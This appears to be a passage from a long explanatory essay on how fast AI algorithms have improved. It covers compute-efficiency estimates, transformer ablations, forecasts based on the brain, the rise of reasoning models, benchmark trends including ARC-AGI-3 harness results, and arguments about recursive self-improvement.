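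Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, measured how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his median result was a 16-fold drop per year, and his overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

These figures measure how quickly others can catch up with a level already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet, so a high catch-up rate doesn't mean that the best models are improving as fast.

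The estimated rate of progress also depends on the performance level at which it is measured. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months at 88%. These rates imply a threefold gain a year at the lower level and an implausible gain of about 250,000-fold at the higher one. Comparing just two models can give even less plausible results. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, and a fivefold gain every month would compound to 240 million-fold in a year.

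The Epoch AI post, by a co-author of the 2024 study, estimates that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. The author admits that this is a rough guess and gives a reason to doubt it. DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient. Yet both are transformers, and the visible differences in design look far too small to explain such a large gain.

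### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, looked for the missing factor by experiment. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one improvement at a time with an older method, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this an ablation. The gains were modest:

- A newer activation function, the rule for how each unit responds to its input, saved a factor of 1.17.
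- A newer way of telling the network where each word stands saved 1.44.
- A change in how and where the network keeps its signals within a normal range saved 1.87.
- A better method for adjusting the parameters during training saved 1.67.

The improvements also added up to less than their separate effects suggested. When the team reverted four components together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate results predicted a factor of 3.55. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer fit it, so the test would exaggerate how much better the modern engine is. Multiplying the gains that separate papers report therefore exaggerates the total.

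Measured from the main design before transformers, the gain was 7.9-fold. Generous allowances for improvements the team did not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

### A gain that grows with the budget

That older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text in order and squeezes everything it has read into a running summary of fixed size. A transformer can look back at each earlier word directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. With C as the training compute, the loss above the floor was

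- LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067
- Transformer in its 2017 form: 74.9 / C^0.089

If two methods have the same exponent, the better one saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Here the exponents differ, so the saving grows with scale. With 10^17 FLOP, the transformer's loss above the floor is 74.9 / 32.6, or 2.3. An LSTM reaches 2.3 when C^0.067 is 17.3, which takes 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP, or 29 times as much compute. The table below shows the same calculation for other compute budgets.

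| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.5 × 10^15 | 6 times |
| 10^17 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 29 times |
| 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130 times |
| 10^21 | 6 × 10^23 | 600 times |
| 1.3 × 10^22 (typical of notable models in 2023) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1,400 times |

The value of the insight roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The transformer would have been useful to a student training toy models, but a company with the budget in the table's last row could hardly have competed without it.

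Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text also matters more at scale, because Kaplan's advice did little harm to small models and a good deal to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's advice | 352 | 72% |
| Correction to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 | 16% |
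| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. Two insights explain 88% of the traceable progress, and most of their value came from the growth in compute. At 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the decade may have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

The total gain is much less certain than the finding that two scale-dependent changes account for most of it. The largest networks had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated their curves across about five more orders of magnitude to reach 2023 compute budgets. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 by one method and from 17 to 2.16 million by another. The two changes still account for most of the gain in every version. But LSTMs became unpopular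 before anyone worked out how to train very large ones well, and better settings might narrow the gap between the exponents.

The study also leaves out most improvements in training data, which may have mattered more than improvements in network design. GPT-2 learned mainly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers could use far larger collections that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. Patel and Han (2026) compared the two kinds of improvement in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* and credited more of the progress since 2019 to data, though they warn against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered.

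In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) notes that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and that Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat now matches it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks for $73. That is about 600 times cheaper. Byrnes roughly guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering that makes fuller use of the chips 2.5, and better data 8. Without the hardware gains, the cost would still have fallen a hundredfold over seven years, or nearly twofold a year.

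### Can an insight do without more compute?

Measured efficiency can rise even when nobody has had a new idea. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer in 2018, invented nothing afterwards, and only trained larger models each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs would still rise every year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger models with a fixed design gains about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and nothing relative to ordinary transformers. So even if efficiency has risen severalfold a year, we can't infer that researchers regularly produce valuable insights, or that progress would continue at that rate if compute stopped growing.

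*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. In the usual model, capability is A × T, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme model, capability is T times whichever of A and T is smaller. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect unless T also rises.

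Compute also affects which ideas researchers recognise as good. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Conversely, a method that improves steeply with scale may lose to the standard one in every small experiment, so researchers who only have the compute for small experiments will drop it.

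This evidence counts against the idea that someone with little compute could overtake everyone through one insight, but not against a sudden leap by a company that already has the compute. If the whole industry had still been using LSTMs in 2023, the first company to try a transformer at that year's scale would have immediately gained the equivalent of about 1,400 times as much compute, without buying more chips. Ngo described this possibility, in which a discovery produces a bigger jump because it comes late.

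The transformer was introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the compute levels of the time, it was worth about a 77-fold increase in compute, compared with 60-fold in the 2024 study. They also use an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers would have reached a 77-fold increase through spending alone in about three years. Within the Llama families, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, so 77 times adds about 0.73, or roughly two thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

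Ideas of this size are rare. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, lists six landmarks on the way to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and long reasoning before an answer in 2024. Three of the six date from 2017 or later, but the list omits failures and near misses, so the apparent acceleration may partly reflect which discoveries seem important now.

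### The brain as proof of a better algorithm

The strongest reason to expect a much better algorithm is that the human brain already uses one. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 FLOP a second is probably enough to match the brain, given the right software. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP by age 30. The largest published estimate for training an AI model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If both figures are right, people learn to run companies and do original science with about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train that model.

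The gap could be much smaller or larger. The methods Carlsmith reviewed mostly gave estimates for the brain between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP a second. At the bottom of that range, the brain uses one fifty-thousandth of the compute of the largest AI training run, and at the top it uses one fifth. The comparison also wrongly assumes that the results are equal. A physicist can pursue one problem for years, while a large language model can answer questions in law, medicine and Portuguese. Some of the model's extra compute goes toward breadth that no human has.

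Evolution also did some of the work before birth. It can't have given us anything like a trained network, because the human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters. But it may have supplied the learning rule, the wiring plan, and a sense of what deserves attention, and finding them took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines put the total compute of all the nervous systems in that search at very roughly 10^41 FLOP. Engineers can search far more cleverly than natural selection, so this figure doesn't predict how much compute they would need, but it does mean that an algorithm that takes little compute to run can take a great deal to find.

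The brain looks more impressive when we consider how little data it needs, a point Pinker raised against GPT-3. By age thirty, a person has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, while the smallest Llama 3 model was trained on tens of thousands of times more text. People also learn from sight, touch and teachers, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless the brain has a better way of learning from few examples.

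Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, takes the brain as proof that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each, and he thinks it runs a single learning algorithm that fits in a small part of the genome. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he points to the range of things people have invented with one brain design.

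Some commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that much is left to gain from better designs, since several new ones match the transformer without clearly beating it. One reply was that all these designs may share a flaw that the brain doesn't have. Another commenter thought that the cortex does much the same job as a transformer, and that language models lack an equivalent of the older brain structures beneath it. On that view, the next advance would add to existing models rather than replace them.

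The brain is good evidence that a system can learn from far less data than today's models use. It is weaker evidence that a system can learn with far less compute, and it is no guide to when anyone will find an algorithm that does so.

### From obscure to superhuman, or step by step?

Byrnes expects the new method to need a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10^22. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough, even for training from scratch. Once someone finds the method, he thinks it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a version that looks irrelevant to one that outdoes humans at nearly everything. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for rapid progress, AI systems put in millions of person-years to cross the same gap.

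The forecast does not depend on AI that improves itself. Byrnes argues that language models were useful early because they imitated human text, while the new method would have to learn everything for itself, as AlphaZero did, and so would look unimpressive until it was nearly complete. He sees nothing to slow progress after that, because researchers who understood the brain in outline could draw on some 100,000 existing papers for the details.

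In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argues that progress will be gradual. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it, so the world will have changed by the time the better one arrives. Christiano also makes a quantitative prediction, which few people in this debate do. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

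In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applies similar reasoning to Byrnes's scenario. He argues that the first version of a brain-like method will be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. He expects that companies with huge data centres will be able to run it anyway, and that they will combine it with language models. By the time anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, he expects that AI on a larger cluster will have been automating much of AI research for over a year. He adds that a simple core doesn't imply a short project, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet people needed many years of work to develop one.

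Byrnes concedes that lucrative technologies rarely advance in sudden leaps that someone could have made years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, may have an elegant proof, but nobody has found one despite a million-dollar prize.

Another commenter argued that evolution keeps only changes that help immediately, so the brain must consist of many separately useful parts. The commenter concluded that engineers who copied some of these parts should see partial results. But although inventors improved the steam engine in small steps, a person who copies one piece by piece may get no motion until the last piece is in place. Byrnes also replies that partial versions can exist and still attract no attention if language models can already do everything they do.

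Byrnes likens language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and AlphaGo to the method he expects. Greenblatt argues that this comparison supports his own view, because the older programs already played at a respectable level and AlphaGo needed a large company's hardware to go further. From AlphaGo Zero's training curve, he estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times the compute. A company with idle data centres could supply that in months, but a hobbyist with one graphics card could not.

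The history of the transformer gives some support to both sides. Byrnes believes that, beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have raised efficiency no more than about tenfold since 2018, or some 30% a year. He takes this as weak evidence that researchers get close to the limit of a new method quickly, as his forecast requires. But early transformers were immediately useful for translation, and five years of growing compute passed before ChatGPT made the design famous. Byrnes answers that the method he expects would need so little compute that nobody would have to wait for larger machines. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the first working version will run on a gaming card or need a data centre.

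## Reasoning models and the speed-up since 2024

Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT. The next big idea, training models to reason at length before answering, spread much faster. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained this way, on 12 September 2024, and within a year Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek had all released similar models. Of all the recent ideas in AI, this one is the most likely to have raised capability quickly on its own.

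### How a model learns to reason

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token it writes. If it has to answer a hard question immediately, it can do very little calculation first. If it writes 10,000 tokens of working, it does thousands of times more, and it can build on its earlier steps. But a model that has only learned to imitate text makes poor use of the extra room. Developers improve this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results:

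1. Take a language model that has already learned from ordinary text (developers call this stage pre-training).
2. Give it a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program with tests.
3. Have the model write many attempts, each with its working followed by an answer.
4. Check the answers automatically.
5. Adjust the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.
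6. Repeat with many more problems.

If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are right, the average score is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each score, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If going back to check a step tends to lead to right answers, the model learns to do it more often, without anyone telling it how to reason. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that it can sometimes solve.

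AlphaGo Zero learned from wins and losses in a similar way. But each result carries little information. A 10,000-token attempt is graded only once, as right or wrong, while pre-training corrects the model at every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each FLOP as pre-training does.

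The training gave developers a second way to use compute, because a model that reasons well can keep improving its answer by reasoning for longer. OpenAI published two charts with o1 that showed scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, and a hundred times more test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. In both charts, the score rose roughly logarithmically with compute.

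### A year's progress in a month

We can estimate the size of the first gain by comparing reasoning models with the ordinary models that came just before them. These are their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI's data of September 2026:

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (129.1) | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | 13.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (141.8) | 7.5 |
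| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (139.7) | 6.6 |

The DeepSeek pair gives the clearest comparison, because the company has said it built R1 on V3's pre-trained model. Outsiders only assume the other pairs are related this way. Ordinary models were improving by about 6 points a year, so DeepSeek gained in 25 days what would otherwise have taken about a year. At Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, R1's horizon would be about two and a half times V3's.

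OpenAI also tried the older approach. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, which had far more pre-training than GPT-4o and no long reasoning. It scored 137.6, five points below o1.

### Why does the break come before o1?

The best score on the index rose by 8.3 points a year up to April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025. This is the source of the often-quoted 90% acceleration. The 90% interval for the size of the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, all before o1-preview came out.

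Part of the explanation is probably statistical. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the break. If capability jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, such a fit could only match the jump by placing the break too early. Epoch AI's later data suggest the error could be about seven months. In those data, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and ordinary models, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year, and the reasoning line was already almost 5 points higher on the day o1-preview was released. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the line for ordinary models in February 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model.

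But ordinary models also began improving faster in 2024. In the same data, the best of them gained only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points in the following year. The small gain in the first year may be partly due to the wide margin of error on GPT-4's score, and to OpenAI having a long lead and releasing nothing much stronger. In the second year, ordinary models may have benefited from better training data and from reinforcement learning, even though they did not reason at length. If so, reasoning explains less of the speed-up than the difference between the two slopes suggests.

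Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible curves, including one that rises to infinity at a particular date, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to early data and checked the predictions against later data. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with a jump between them and progress two to three times faster afterwards. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The report also warns that this split does not isolate the effect of long reasoning, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute within the same few months.

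The fourth measure, built from the WeirdML programming benchmark, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies have been training their models. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed a speed-up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. *General capability*, a forum post about the vertical axes of AI charts, objects that the choice of available benchmarks depends on the models. If researchers mostly write tests of skills that models are starting to acquire, an index built from those tests will exaggerate how broadly the models have improved.

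Since September 2024 the index has risen in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models up to June 2026, gives a score of 165.3 for the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and Astra scored 166. On this evidence, reasoning models brought one jump in the index and a faster rate of growth, and that rate has not increased since.

### Newer readings of the time horizon

In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon doubled every 89 days on data since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. These rates are equivalent to 17-fold and 3.6-fold growth a year. Epoch AI had found a speed-up of only 40% in METR's earlier data, starting in October 2024, but METR has since added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

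Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

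Most of the growth from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes took place in this easy stretch, but the later growth did not. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. To grow from 40 minutes to 12 hours in under 14 months, the horizon had to double about every 100 days. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from about 60 to 140 days. Even doubling every 140 days is faster than the long-run average. Lee questions the last few months of that period, when the horizon appeared to double in two months, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether it really did.

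METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

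*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post on Ramez Naam's site, argues that the benchmark trend does not describe real work. It cites OpenAI's data on the company's own research tasks, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The data cover only one company and four months, but like METR's new results and WeirdML, they suggest that the speed-up is strongest where answers are easy to check.

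### ARC-AGI, twice overtaken

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles should be a harder test for models trained on mathematics and code. In May 2025 the best language models scored 3.0% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The best ECI score rose by about 15 points over the same period, roughly the usual amount for that length of time. We would expect steady progress on the index to produce a jump like this, because the link between capability and puzzle scores is S-shaped.

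The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. It scores AI by how few actions it needs compared with those people, so a score isn't the percentage of games solved. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

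Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference lies in the harness, the software that decides what a model sees and remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost of run | Provider's harness | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
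| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had learned how important this was in July, when it examined Sol's poor results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software deleted Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again before every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history,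 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because it treats them all alike. The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, did this when they set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness.

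Other developers have since brought older models up to the same level. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, a July model that scores 30.2% with the standard harness. Some of the ability that seemed to arrive with Astra in September was therefore already present in July, but the software around the models had kept them from using it. A new harness can look like a leap in intelligence even though nobody has retrained the model. In Astra's case, the better result also cost less.

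The jump on the standard harness is still large, but it is hard to interpret as a gain in general ability. Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%, although they are within a point of each other on the ECI. Astra scored 62.7% and is about 5 ECI points above Sol. A 5-point difference would explain that gap only if the test had a slope of about 0.6, nearly three times the slope Epoch AI found for ARC-AGI's first version. Astra probably improved much more at exploring unfamiliar games than it did overall. ARC Prize calls the result a step change, but says it is not claiming that Astra matches human intelligence in general, because the games have fixed rules and goals.

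### A small addition to the training bill

The first reasoning models made a year's worth of progress on the index with very little extra training. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning for o1 took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and that for o3, released seven months after o1-preview, it took about 10%. DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on R1's extra training, roughly a twentieth of what it spent training V3.

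Scaling up reinforcement learning took little compute because developers started from almost none. The next table shows how total training compute changes with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning while pre-training stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning (pre-training = 1) | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
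| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

On OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute gives about the same gain on AIME. The early increases added 9% and then 82% to total training compute, while the later ones multiply it. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning had caught up with pre-training in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used between 10% and 100% as much compute as its pre-training. On either account, xAI could make few further tenfold increases before they greatly raised its total training compute. The returns had been logarithmic all along, and progress was fast because companies could make several tenfold increases in a year for little money.

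Ord argues that the returns to reinforcement learning are also poor. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised scores by only half as many points as a hundredfold increase in test-time compute, so he calculates that matching the jump from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits his calculation. He also estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase, which for Grok 4 would take five years of the world's electricity.

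The millionfold figure is much less certain than the 10,000-fold one. It relies on the assumption, based partly on Jones's work on Hex, that a hundred times more pre-training is equivalent to a thousand times more test-time compute. But Jones found that ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search, so a hundred times would replace about 225 times. With that number, Ord's method gives a 50,000-fold increase. That would still be far too expensive for Grok 4's owners, but it is a twentieth of the original figure, so the result is very sensitive to a rough estimate of how much test-time compute pre-training can replace.

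Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts that OpenAI published without full details. It also predicts that newer methods will do better. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Companies have also put much of their effort since o3 into teaching models new kinds of task, which a chart of AIME scores can't show.

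Ord wrote in November 2025 that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring another jump or two before it became too expensive. The best ECI score then rose from 153 to 166 in under ten months, slightly faster than the trend, so the slowdown he expected had not appeared on the index by September 2026. This doesn't refute him, because OpenAI credits Astra to pre-training as well as reinforcement learning and has not published the compute used for either.

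### Paying for each answer

Ord also argues that most of the gain comes from longer reasoning, which users have to pay for again with every question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming the newer model was built on the older one. He measures how much better the newer model does when it writes no more than the older one. He credits that part of the gain to better training and the rest to the extra length.

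| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning was about 30 times the length of the older model's answers, so each answer cost about 30 times as much. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to credit about half the gain to training. They counted all of the new model's improvement with reasoning switched off as a training gain, but even then its answers were about twice as long as the old model's. Ord's correction for this is reasonable, though he tested only one pair of models. His split also leaves out how training and longer answers work together, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times the length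 without the training.

Ord concludes that extra test-time compute gives a model more time to solve a problem but does not make it more intelligent. Similarly, we wouldn't call a student more intelligent for getting a week for an exam instead of an hour. But Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has also let models complete tasks that no amount of test-time compute would have let them complete before, including many of METR's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer reasoning typically level off.

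More reasoning does not always cost more, either. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's runs at maximum effort were the cheapest on both harnesses, probably because it planned better and wasted fewer moves. They still cost far more than human testers. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 spent on the 99.9% run would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts, many times the number of games in the test. At electricity prices, the energy a tester's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

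### How quickly the price falls

High prices at launch matter less if they soon fall. Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% of them right. In December GPT-5.2 did as well with 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 5 to 10 times a year overall, though it calls this estimate very rough. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

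The price is falling because chips are getting cheaper, models are learning to reason more concisely, and developers are distilling large models into smaller ones. Distillation also lets a small model get some of the benefit of long reasoning through training, since it learns from reasoning that the large model has already done.

Estimates of how fast prices are falling differ widely. Epoch AI's March 2025 analysis found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, with a median of 50. Epoch now considers that analysis poor evidence for reasoning models, because it ignored their much longer answers and because models may have seen the test questions in training. Gundlach's group at MIT studied prices in 2025 and found that they fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but attributed only about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware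 and competition between sellers.

All of these figures may overstate how capable the cheaper models are. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use and fail more easily on unfamiliar work. Distillation may also be unable to produce a capable general model below a certain size, in which case the price will fall more slowly.

Last year's best results can now be had for a fraction of last year's price, but the price of the best performance available has not fallen in the same way. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol did, and TNW reports that it costs 75% more per task at maximum effort.

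## AI systems that speed up AI research

Human researchers came up with the transformer, the Chinchilla rule and the training methods behind reasoning models. If AI systems could do that work, each improvement might help produce the next one, and progress could speed up even if nobody hired more researchers or bought more chips. This feedback is the oldest reason for expecting a sudden rise in machine intelligence.

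### From Good's argument to a 36-month countdown

Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine surpassed people at designing machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and people would never need to invent anything else.

The conclusion also depends on a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out in 2012, that a gain in intelligence must bring a gain of the same size in the systems the improved machine can design. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds one 5% more intelligent than itself, and the gain keeps halving. The machines' intelligence then levels off about 21% above that of the people who built the first one.

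Yudkowsky turned the argument into a calculation in 2013, after a conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's graph of Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, ran on unchanged past the point where a cheap computer matched a billion human brains. Yudkowsky thought that faster engineers should beat the old trend. Suppose human engineers double computer speed every 18 months. Researchers who run on computers also take 18 months for their first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 9 months and the third takes 4.5:

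18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

After 36 months, the formula gives infinite speed. (This assumes that the researchers move to faster machines only at the end of each step. If they sped up continuously, the limit would come after 26 months.)

Yudkowsky calls this as naive as Kurzweil's unchanged trend. It ignores physical limits, and it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought and that chip-making involves nothing except thought. We can relax the last two assumptions one at a time:

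- **Rising difficulty.** In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that is roughly 14% more effort each time. With this correction, the countdown lasts 42 months instead of 36.
- **Waiting.** Suppose that only half of the first 18 months goes on thinking, and the other half on building factories, which takes as long as ever. The doublings then take 18, 13.5, 11.25 and 10.1 months, and never less than 9. Computers end up improving twice as fast as before, but there is no countdown.

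For chips, then, waiting matters far more than rising difficulty. Computer scientists call the effect of waiting Amdahl's law: as you speed up one part of a job, the other parts increasingly determine how long it takes.

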